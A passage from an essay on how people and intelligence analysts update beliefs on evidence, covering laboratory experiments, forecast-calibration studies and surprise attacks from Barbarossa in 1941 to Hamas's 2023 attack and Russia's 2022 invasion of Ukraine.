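Historians of 1941 can read what the officers concluded, but they have to guess how much weight each officer gave to each report. In an experiment, researchers choose the evidence and can calculate how much it should change a person's belief. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments since the 1960s, mostly with volunteers and occasionally with professional intelligence analysts.

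### Moving too little and moving too far

The classic task uses two bags of red and blue poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The four blues cancel four of the reds. The other four reds each have a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so together they raise the odds that the bag is the mostly red one from 1 to 1 to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

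People typically answer between 70% and 80%, though a single red chip would already justify 70%. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, the psychologist Edwards (2013) called this habit conservatism. He reported that opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but by too little. He roughly estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

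In three earlier experiments, reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) tested what makes the shortfall larger or smaller. They found that it did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but that it shrank when each item of evidence was less diagnostic.

Psychologists disagreed about whether people misjudge how strongly each chip counts as evidence, or judge each chip correctly and then combine the evidence badly. The difference matters for intelligence work because a formula like the one in the CIA's trials can combine the evidence but cannot correct a wrong likelihood.

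Another proposal was that people average new evidence with their existing belief. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of an attack and receives a report that would justify only 60% confidence by itself (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). By Bayes' rule, his confidence should rise to 93%. If he averages, it falls below 90%, even though the report is evidence for an attack.

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described problems in which people revised their estimates too much in response to evidence. In the best known, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A taxi hits someone at night and drives away, and a witness says it was blue. In tests, the witness identified the colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of a blue taxi are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the probability that the taxi was blue is 41%. Most people say 80%, which is the witness's accuracy, and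 ignore how few taxis are blue. Going from 15% to 80% would require a likelihood ratio of about 23. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is before considering any evidence about the particular case.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

For decades, researchers had these results but no agreed rule for when people would do one or the other. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, trace part of the difference to the strength of the evidence. People often know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strongly. If they allow for that uncertainty, they move their estimate of its strength towards a middle value, and so overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence.

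Augenblick and colleagues tested this on 500 online volunteers. A computer picked one of two decks, which held different shares of diamonds and spades, and showed a single card from it. The volunteers then gave the probability that the card came from each deck. Earlier experimenters had rarely used very weak evidence. In the published studies with comparable single signals, the more informative outcome was always at least 60% likely, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or more. Augenblick and colleagues used evidence that ranged from almost no information to a likelihood ratio of about 20.

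Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average the volunteers treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average response followed the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The two sides are equal at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The table applies the curve to an analyst who starts with a 10% probability of attack.

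| True likelihood ratio | Ratio as perceived | Correct posterior | Posterior with the perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| 1.24 (the Israeli finance minister's remark) | 1.31 | 12.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31% | 26% |
| 17 | 7 | 65% | 44% |

The error on a single weak item is tiny and becomes serious only over a long run of them. Eleven remarks like the finance minister's should raise the analyst's estimate from 10% to about 54%, but if he overrates each one as the volunteers did, it reaches 69%. Real warning traffic also contains reassuring items, which he would overrate too, so his estimate would swing more than the evidence justified. When a strong item arrived, he would adjust his estimate too little.

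That last error is too small to explain some of the misjudgements of 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell's figures give the late-November reports a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 for Borneo over Thailand as Japan's next objective. An analyst who perceived that ratio as 3 would still have thought Borneo two and a half times as likely as Thailand, yet ONI and the Army both kept ranking Thailand first.

The results also depend on how the evidence arrives, since the volunteers reacted less to several cards than to a single card with the same total strength. The curve would put the answer to the bag-and-chips problem at roughly 90%, but people usually give an even lower answer, 70% to 80%. If analysts behave the same way, one who revises an estimate after every cable may change it too much, while one who reads a month's cables in one sitting may change it too little.

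Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A basket is weak evidence of the result early in a game and strong evidence near the end. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight that past games justified, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of the justified weight.

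For betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, the researchers used a different test, which compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. For someone who updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. An analyst who goes from 10% to 30% and back to 10% has a movement of 0.08 and has removed no uncertainty. One such swing may be justified, but a file full of them would show that he was overreacting.

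They applied this test to about 260,000 sporting events and roughly twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the outcome was far off, beliefs moved too much. In the last two weeks of an option contract, they moved about the right amount or too little. A warning staff with the same habit would overreact to scattered signs months ahead and respond too weakly in the final days. Stark's alert of October 1941 and Kimmel's calm reading of the code-burning orders in December fit that pattern, though both men had other reasons for what they did.

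The explanation holds only if people notice an item, know which way it points, can estimate its strength reasonably well and realise that their estimate is rough. Analysts often don't know which way warning evidence points. Those of 1941 disagreed about what the carriers' radio silence meant, and people who are unsure which way evidence points tend to stay close to their initial judgment.

People may also underreact or overreact to the same evidence depending on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found that participants given the same information underreacted when judging a hidden state and overreacted when predicting an outcome. Slides by Bastianello and Imas (2025), *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report underreaction in inference experiments and overreaction in surveys of economic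 forecasters, with more overreaction at longer horizons. An analyst could therefore be too slow to conclude that Tokyo had already decided on war and too quick to predict an attack next month.

The number of possibilities may also matter. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model that predicts overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy. Six possible targets and a crowded radio spectrum fit that description better than two decks of cards do.

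### Analysts judging an enemy's route

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested US Army intelligence analysts, who, unlike those volunteers, watched for attacks for a living. Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose the most likely of three routes for the enemy's attack, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports and revised their answer after each round.

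The reports should not have changed the analysts' views much, because in each round three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. But confidence started high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had chosen. When the analysts later scored all 45 reports, they usually recognised the contradictory ones as contradictory but gave them less weight than the supporting ones. They treated many as neutral and a few as deliberate deception.

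A modest imbalance of this kind can produce near-certainty. Suppose a pair of analysts starts at 60% for the northern route and 40% for the southern, and each relevant report has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they weigh the reports correctly, they will still be at 60% after nine reports on each side. If they give each southern report a ratio of only 1.5, the odds for the north grow by a third with every two reports, one from each side. After nine on each side, the odds have risen thirteenfold, and the analysts are 95% sure of the north on evidence that favours neither route. Analysts who started at 60% for the south and discounted northern reports in the same way would be 95% sure of the south.

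The analysts had reason to suspect deception, but they suspected it mainly in reports they disliked. In 1941 the Americans found the planted evidence easy to believe.

Fifteen years later, a team that included Lehner repeated the test on a harder problem (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*). The team recruited 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. The participants had to judge what caused the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. They divided 100 points among three possible causes: a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, or a device that the gun captain had planted. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and half of them scored the evidence in a matrix as they went, a method intended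 to reduce bias.

The experimenters arranged the evidence so that the friction theory looked weak at first and strongest at the end. On average, both groups still gave the most points to the ramming theory after the last round. This only weakly supports the idea that people cling to first impressions, because nobody has established what caused the explosion and the experimenters themselves decided which ranking was "correct".

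The scores for individual items are better evidence. The more points participants had given a theory, the more strongly they rated later evidence in its favour, with a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They misread whether an item counted for or against a theory in only 14 of 984 cases, so the bias was in how much weight they gave the evidence, as it had been for the Army analysts. The bias was weaker among participants who had worked as analysts, with a correlation of 0.23 against 0.47 for the rest.

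Part of that correlation may come from the engineers' knowledge rather than bias. An engineer who finds a mechanical cause more plausible will tend to give it more points and to find later mechanical evidence more convincing, because both judgements draw on the same knowledge. An experiment with 24 people cannot separate this effect from a belief that distorts how people read new evidence. The Army analysts' result is harder to explain this way, because their confidence rose after they read balanced reports, whichever route they favoured.

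Both experiments suggest that people give too much weight to early evidence. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever the order of independent items, so any effect of order is an error. Many laboratory studies, however, found that people gave too much weight to the latest item. Cheikes and colleagues note that those studies typically used very little evidence, and that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's experiments varied only two critical items. Leonard Adelman, a member of Cheikes's team, found in 1997 that either effect could appear, depending on whether the situation let people explain away the later, contrary information.

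In December 1941, officers could easily find explanations for warning signs. By the time the code-burning orders came, most officers were already convinced that the offensive would be in the south, and Kimmel took the orders as a precaution. Officers might have given the orders more weight if they had arrived in the first week of the crisis.

### Forecasts made at work

Experiments on scenarios don't show how analysts perform on their real tasks. Mandel and Barnes (2014) could check this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* because 15 analysts at a Canadian government office, who covered the Middle East and Africa, had recorded numerical odds for their forecasts. Between 2005 and 2011, they rated the likelihood of each forecast from 0 to 10 in internal drafts. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within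 six months. Outside experts later judged what had happened.

Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. These probabilities accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

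When the Canadians erred, they were too cautious. The correction that best fitted their record raised a forecast of 75% to 90%, and one of 90% to certainty. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, but accuracy remained high when they scored these as partly right or unknown.

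Friedman (2025) reached almost the opposite result with a much larger group in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly three-quarters of them serving officers, at four military colleges. They made about 63,000 judgements on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

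| Probability stated | True, for the officials | True, for volunteers in a forecasting tournament | True, for online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The tournament was the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,000 people forecast world events. The online workers answered one of the officials' own surveys. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they were so overconfident that they scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

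Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever a question proposed. He asked some for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, when they should have totalled at most 100%. This effect could encourage false alerts if a chief keeps asking about one attack. It also makes an attack on a target nobody asks about seem less likely by comparison, and in 1941 the Army's lists of Japanese objectives gave its officers no reason to ask about Oahu.

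The two studies measured different things. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions quickly and alone, on subjects they had not chosen. The Canadians were specialists who chose what to forecast, consulted colleagues and passed their drafts to a manager. Friedman describes his results as a measure of intuition and thinks an office's procedures may correct overconfidence or overcorrect it. Other records are mixed. He cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved with time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 American forecasts and found them overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

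When Friedman's officials gave something a 10% chance of being true, it was true 32% of the time. The best correction for the Canadian office's forecasts changed 10% to zero. A commander who doesn't know a source's record cannot tell whether its "10%" means about one chance in three or almost none.

### Rare attacks and planted evidence

A warning analyst's work differs from these tests in ways that could make the errors larger, smaller or not errors at all. In the bag task, the experimenter tells participants that 70% of the chips are red. Layton had to estimate for himself how often radio traffic would contain no messages addressed to a Japanese carrier force at sea. Because the bag task supplies the likelihoods, it does not test how well analysts estimate them.

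Human sources, unlike chips, can also lie or repeat each other. In the early 1970s, critics argued that conservatism might be an artefact of the laboratory. For example, suppose a participant hears of the chips from a messenger who gets the colour wrong three times in ten. A report of a red chip then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 instead of 2.3, and 8 reds in 12 reports justify 78% instead of 97%, which matches a typical answer to the original problem. People who have learned to allow for unreliable sources would look conservative in the laboratory, even though their judgements would be right outside it.

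The same goes for strong evidence that an enemy might have planted, such as Cast's bearings on *Akagi*. Treating strong evidence as only moderately strong is a mistake with cards but good practice against a competent deceiver, provided the analyst also does it with evidence he likes.

Findings on base-rate neglect are harder to apply to attack warning. Augenblick and colleagues tried priors of a half, a third and a quarter, and found only a little neglect, mostly when the signal was strong. The prior probability of an attack on a given base in a given week is hundreds of times smaller. Someone who ignored a prior of 1 in 1,000 would read a report with a likelihood ratio of 20 as a 95% chance of attack, when the right figure is 2%, and would raise an alarm every few weeks. The officers of 1941 made the opposite mistake when they discarded Grew's rumour. Unlike people given a base rate in a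 written problem, they knew from experience how often alarms came to nothing.

Records of real forecasts have a different weakness. The events in the Canadian set split roughly 60–40 between happening and not happening, so the scores reflect skill at ordinary political questions and are a poor guide to skill at judging an event that happens once in a hundred crises. An analyst who assesses 100 crises, one of which ends in an attack, gets a Brier score of 0.0100 by always giving attack a probability of zero and 0.0099 by always giving it 1%. A commander who thinks a missed alert is more than a hundred times as harmful as a false one would never go on alert given the first forecast, but would do so in every crisis given the second.

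## Do other surprise attacks show the same errors?

Some features of the Pearl Harbor failure may be peculiar to it. The Americans could not read the Japanese fleet's messages, and they translated the consular message that came closest to revealing the target only after the attack. The governments surprised by Germany in 1941, China in 1950, Egypt and Syria in 1973, and Hamas in 2023 mostly had better evidence. In each case, officials also believed something about the enemy that seemed to rule out the attack.

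### Germany attacks the Soviet Union, June 1941

About three million German soldiers invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, after a build-up lasting most of a year. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. Greenspan writes on History.com that 47 messages in the last ten days before the invasion reportedly gave the date exactly or nearly so.

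Stalin was certain that Hitler would settle with Britain before turning east. He also expected Hitler to present demands first, so he could interpret the troops on the border as a means of extorting territory or supplies. The German high command encouraged the first belief with Operations Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway (Ziemke, *Stalin Deceived*). Murphy prints two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that the troops were in the east to escape British bombing, though the letters may not be authentic.

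Because Stalin expected an ultimatum before any German attack, he took each day without one as evidence of safety. Suppose the build-up alone had made an attack in the coming week 50% likely, and that Hitler would make no demands in a week when he did not mean to attack. If Stalin was 95% sure that an ultimatum would come before any attack, hearing nothing should have cut the probability of an attack to about 5%. If he was only 70% sure, it should have cut it to 23%. Recent history gave him little reason to be 95% sure. Hitler had made demands on Czechoslovakia and Poland, but he had invaded Norway, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia without giving notice. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with access to the German embassy in Tokyo, reported that the invasion would begin without an ultimatum, according to the magazine Global Village Space, but Stalin ridiculed him.

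The dates in the warnings gave Stalin a better reason to doubt them. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the warnings gave at least fourteen specific dates, nearly all of which had passed by 21 June. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the Russian historian Kirill Anderson argues that Soviet leaders knew Germany was preparing for war and were unsure only of the timing.

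Some of those dates were probably right when the agents sent them, because Hitler had wanted his army ready by 15 May and then postponed the attack. When an attack is postponed, analysts see a warning followed by no attack, just as they would if nobody had planned one. If a warning has raised the probability of a real plan to 60%, and one attacker in three postpones, the probability should fall to 33% when the date passes without an attack. An analyst who lowers it to where it stood before the warning discards most of what he learned from it. The fourteen dates were also not fourteen separate failures, since one postponement makes every report of the old date wrong.

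Stalin's intelligence chiefs knew what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin and prospered. American officers in 1941, by contrast, could disagree with Kimmel or Stark and keep their jobs.

Steury thinks Murphy treats too many items as warnings. German troop movements in the summer of 1940, for example, may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the 47 correct dates without knowing how many reports from the same ten days gave other dates or predicted peace. But Stalin did not need the date to put his army on alert, and the troops opposite him could attack whenever Hitler chose. Better updating would very likely have changed the forecast in this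 case, though Stalin's fear of provoking Hitler might still have kept him from acting on it.

### China enters the Korean War, autumn 1950

In the autumn of 1950 an American-led United Nations army drove the North Koreans back towards the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China. On the night of 26 November some 300,000 Chinese soldiers who were already in Korea attacked the UN army. American charts showed 12 Chinese divisions in Korea, but there were 30.

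Cohen's *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (1988) shows that Washington and General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo had doubted the threat for different reasons. The CIA thought China would intervene on a large scale only as part of a world war that Moscow had decided to start. It also thought the best moment had passed, since the North Korean army was already beaten. Its October estimate, *Critical Situations in the Far East*, judged Chinese troops capable of intervening "effectively, but not necessarily decisively". MacArthur's staff relied on air power. They had studied how bombing cut North Korean divisions' supplies to as little as a tenth of what the divisions needed, and assumed it would do the same to the Chinese.

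The contrary evidence was strong. On 3 October the Indian ambassador in Beijing passed on a warning from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that China would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. MacArthur's staff tracked the regular Chinese army in Manchuria as it grew from 116,000 men in July to more than 400,000 in early November. At the end of October Chinese troops destroyed several South Korean regiments and inflicted heavy losses on an American one.

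American officers and officials interpreted each piece of evidence in a way that fit the forecast. Officials in Washington thought the threat might be a bluff. The Eighth Army assumed that its first Chinese prisoners were replacements in North Korean units. The CIA decided, based on one or two radio broadcasts, that China wanted to protect its border and the power stations on the Yalu. When the Chinese broke off their attack in early November, American commanders concluded that they had beaten the Chinese. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, later wrote that he had meant to look weak and draw the Americans in. On 24 November a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, found no definitive sign that China had decided on a large offensive.

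*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) shows that National Security Council papers hardly mentioned Chinese intervention in Korea in early July 1950 but called it a strong possibility by late August. Most officials became more worried as the warnings came in but still judged a full-scale attack unlikely. The University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick reports produced a similar result, with volunteers slower to believe in war than in peace. When their own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they gave about 6 to 1.

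In 1968 the CIA tested whether Bayes' rule would have done better, in Intelligence Report 0605/68, *Bayes' Theorem in the Korean War*. The published version is heavily redacted, and *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020), a blog article, summarises what remains. CIA analysts converted the verbal judgements of 15 September 1950 into probabilities, with "almost certainly not" as 10% and "probably not" as 30%, then updated them with each later item of evidence.

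| Hypothesis | Probability on 15 September 1950 |
|---|---|
| China sends more than 100,000 troops into full combat | 10% |
| China intervenes without large numbers of combat troops | 30% |
| China sends no combat troops | 60% |

By mid-November the probability of the first hypothesis had risen from 10% to 75%. The odds went from 1 to 9 to 3 to 1, so the evidence from those two months had a combined likelihood ratio of 27.

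The CIA's analysts chose the likelihoods 18 years later, when they knew what China had done. Fischhoff's students showed a hindsight effect equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 2.6. Removing an effect of that size leaves a ratio of about 10 to 14 and a probability of 54% to 61%, still far above the official view at the time. Outsiders cannot check the individual likelihoods because they are redacted.

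A more serious weakness is that the hypothesis partly described what had already happened. By 20 October four Chinese armies of some 30,000 men each had crossed the Yalu. By mid-November the analysts were estimating the chance that more than 100,000 Chinese troops would enter Korea, when about 300,000 were already there. The estimate was still useful, though more as detection than as forecasting, because MacArthur's staff thought on 25 November that they faced about 70,000.

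A better estimate of the probability that China would intervene would have helped Washington more than MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo, where his staff already expected to fight nine to twelve Chinese divisions on the way to the Yalu. Cohen thinks the staff's worst mistake was to treat the Chinese army as a poorer copy of the North Korean one. Chinese units moved at night, carried little and had few radios, so neither bombing nor radio interception worked as expected. Blum and Paté-Cornell's calculation for 1941 would have missed this kind of error too, because it estimates where and when the enemy will strike and takes the enemy's skill for granted.

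The clearest dissenter was Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office. From 1 November he argued persistently that China had large aims, but he worked outside the military chain that was planning the advance. Accounts differ on how much of the wider failure was the fault of Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief. Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, in a 2017 book on intelligence success and failure, argue that he filtered the evidence to suit MacArthur. As Friedman recounts their case, Willoughby insisted that captured Chinese soldiers were North Koreans, and later that they were only volunteers. Cohen thinks such accounts oversimplify, and points out that in early November Willoughby's staff was gloomier than the Pentagon, warning that China could quickly commit 29 divisions.

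The CIA's other replay had a different result. Zlotnick's group re-examined the evidence on Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, starting from odds of 10 to 1 against a shipment. By mid-September the odds were still 3 to 1 against, so the agency's estimate that month that the Soviet Union would not send the missiles was wrong but reasonable on this evidence. By the first week of October the odds were even.

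### Egypt and Syria attack Israel, October 1973

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence held a belief it called "the Concept". *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973* gives its main assumption, that Egypt would not attack until it could deal with the Israeli air force. The Concept also held that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The belief had good sources, and it described Egyptian policy accurately until late 1972, when President Anwar Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. Israeli intelligence kept the belief after the policy changed, just as American analysts had kept expecting Japan to follow its old naval strategy.

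In early October 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, and Syria did the same opposite the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence thought that Egypt was holding its annual autumn exercise and that Syria feared an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. When the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, the chief of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, still rated the probability of war as low.

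An analyst who treats such a rule as fixed cannot learn from the evidence. Suppose he is 95% sure that Egypt will wait for better aircraft before attacking, and would put the chance of war at 50% if he were wrong about that. His probability of war is then 2.5%. If he receives reports that are 20 times as likely if war is coming as if it is not, that probability should rise to 34%. His confidence in the rule should also fall from 95% to 64%, because evidence of an attack is evidence against any belief that rules one out. The Israeli analysts interpreted the reports in light of the Concept without considering whether the reports made it less likely to be true.

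Israel's leaders trusted a secret source inside Egypt, called the "special means of collection", to reveal preparations for war. Its exact nature is still classified. Zeira's other error was declining to activate it and misleading his superiors about this, according to the reviews of Bar-Joseph and McDermott's book by Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15*. The leaders therefore took the lack of warnings from the source as evidence against war, when it could not have produced any. Suppose a minister put the chance of war at 20% and thought the source would detect 90% of real preparations. Hearing nothing from a working source would lower his estimate to about 2%, but hearing nothing from one that is switched off should leave it at 20%.

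According to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, Bar-Joseph has since argued that failures of warning often begin with deliberate acts by intelligence chiefs. Zeira's decision fits that description better than anything in the American record of 1941. His superiors also had reason to trust him, since in May 1973 he had correctly forecast that there would be no war while others urged mobilisation. But an official who always forecast peace would also have been right, so his success was little evidence that he could recognise a real attack.

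Israel appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commission found that military intelligence had ample warning signs but misread them because of its persistent faith in the Concept. It recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar. It also revealed that Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an analyst at Southern Command, had written papers on 1 and 3 October warning that the exercise might be cover for an attack, and that his superior had not passed them on.

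Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), admires the commission's account of the obstacles the officers created for themselves, but thinks chance noise and deliberate Arab deception mattered too. The deception was simple. Egypt had held exercises before without going to war, so another one was about equally likely whether or not it planned to attack (a likelihood ratio near 1).

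Israel's leaders had counted on several days' warning but got about ten hours, after a senior Egyptian source told the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, on the night of 5 October that war was imminent. If they had trusted the Concept less, they could reasonably have put the chance of war at one in three a day or two earlier, based on the same reports. That would have justified mobilising, because Israel depended on calling up its reserves.

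### Hamas attacks Israel, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of the Gaza Strip. They and others killed nearly 1,200 people and abducted 251, according to Quillette's *Israel’s Perfect Failure* (2025). The central finding of the Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, was that officers had believed Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*. The military also believed that it had deterred Hamas in an eleven-day war in May 2021. DW reported that planners had allowed for a ground attack from up to eight points along the border, while Hamas had prepared more than 60.

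Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan of attack, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* and JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* both report that officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic, but Ynet says Israel obtained it in 2018 and JNS says 2022.

In an email that IDA, an American research institute, reprints, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, told senior intelligence officers that Hamas was training for its plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Armed groups write many plans that they never carry out, so there was an argument for discounting a plan beyond Hamas's abilities. The training was stronger evidence, because it takes men and money, and a group is much less likely to rehearse a plan it has shelved. The warning went to the intelligence chief of the Gaza Division, among others,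 and did not change the forecast.

Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, learned of the plan only after the war began, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The article also reports that intelligence officials had brought the plan to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention in 2018. Stark and Turner made a similar mistake when they assumed that Kimmel was receiving Magic.

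During the night of 6 October, Hamas activated a number of Israeli mobile phone cards in Gaza. According to Michigan Public's (2025) report on an inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, its agents discounted this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same season a year before. One false alarm should have reduced the weight they gave the signal, but not to zero. Suppose Hamas would activate the cards on the night before half of its attacks, and had otherwise done so on one night in the past year. Activation would then be about 180 times as likely on the night before an attack as on any other night. If the agents had expected a large attack once in ten years, the activation alone would have raised the probability that one was imminent to about 5%.

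The precedent may have misled the agents. Ynet reports that Hamas first planned its invasion for the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022, then for Passover 2023, and postponed it each time. If the phone cards of 2022 were meant for the postponed attack, the agents took signs of a real plan as proof that such signs were harmless. The published accounts do not connect the cards to the postponed attack, but both date from the same season.

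At 3 a.m., according to Ynet, the head of Southern Command repeated in a telephone call assumptions about Hamas that he himself had warned against. By 4:30 the head of the Shin Bet was briefing his deputies on the worrying signs, and the security services sent a small team south. The attack began at about 6:30.

Later findings have spread the blame widely. In November 2025 a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries and named six main causes, including a misperception of Hamas and a failure to deal with "Jericho Wall" (Lappin, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). Israel National News lists faults in the general staff, the operations and intelligence directorates, Southern Command and the Gaza Division. The inquiries also found that research and collection staff had lost much of their familiarity with Hamas's language, religion and outlook,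 according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). The panel and the inquiries all belonged to the organisations that had failed. As of March 2025 Netanyahu refused to allow a state commission like the one Agranat led, arguing that it would be biased.

Better updating could have produced a probability high enough to put troops along the border the night before the 7 October attack, which would have taken only a few hours. A confident forecast would still have been impossible, since nobody in Israel knew the date.

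### Russia invades Ukraine, February 2022

American intelligence correctly warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the autumn of 2021 it had found a Russian military build-up around Ukraine and signs of a plan to use those forces. In November President Joe Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell the Kremlin what the United States knew. In December American officials described to reporters a planned offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government publicly accused Russia of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that President Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later.

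The French and German services saw the same troops and much of the American reporting, but most of their analysts did not expect a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that his services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The head of French military intelligence left his post within weeks. Bruno Kahl, who led Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

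The French were right about how much Russia would lose by invading, but they assumed that Putin saw it as they did. Like the Concept, their belief gave a good reason why a sensible enemy would not attack. Two services can also disagree this far without either misreading a report. Suppose that before the build-up one thinks Russia is 30% likely to invade rather than bluff, and the other, giving more weight to Russia's likely losses, says 5%. Both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if Russia plans to invade as if it is bluffing. The first should now put the chance of invasion at 79%, and the second at 32%. American and British officials shared many conclusions but guarded their sources, so a sceptical ally could not judge whether the right multiple was nine or two. Memories of 2003, when both governments had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, made the lower figure seem more plausible.

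American officials handled a wrong date better than Stalin had. They told allies that Russia might invade Ukraine on 16 February 2022. On the 15th Russia announced that some units were going home, and no attack came on the 16th. American officials checked the claim, reported that Russia was adding troops, and kept forecasting an invasion.

Many of the analysts who correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine expected Kyiv to fall within days, because they overrated the Russian army and underrated the Ukrainian one. MacArthur's staff had similarly misjudged how the war in Korea would go. The French, who were wrong about the invasion, better understood how costly it would be.

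### What a study of failures leaves out

According to a Quillette article, every attacker since 1939 that sought surprise at the outbreak of a war achieved it. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is at least a partial exception, because Washington and London publicly warned of it beforehand, though Russia denied until the last days that it would invade. The larger problem is that the claim omits cases such as attacks that an enemy called off because the target was ready and warnings that no attack followed.

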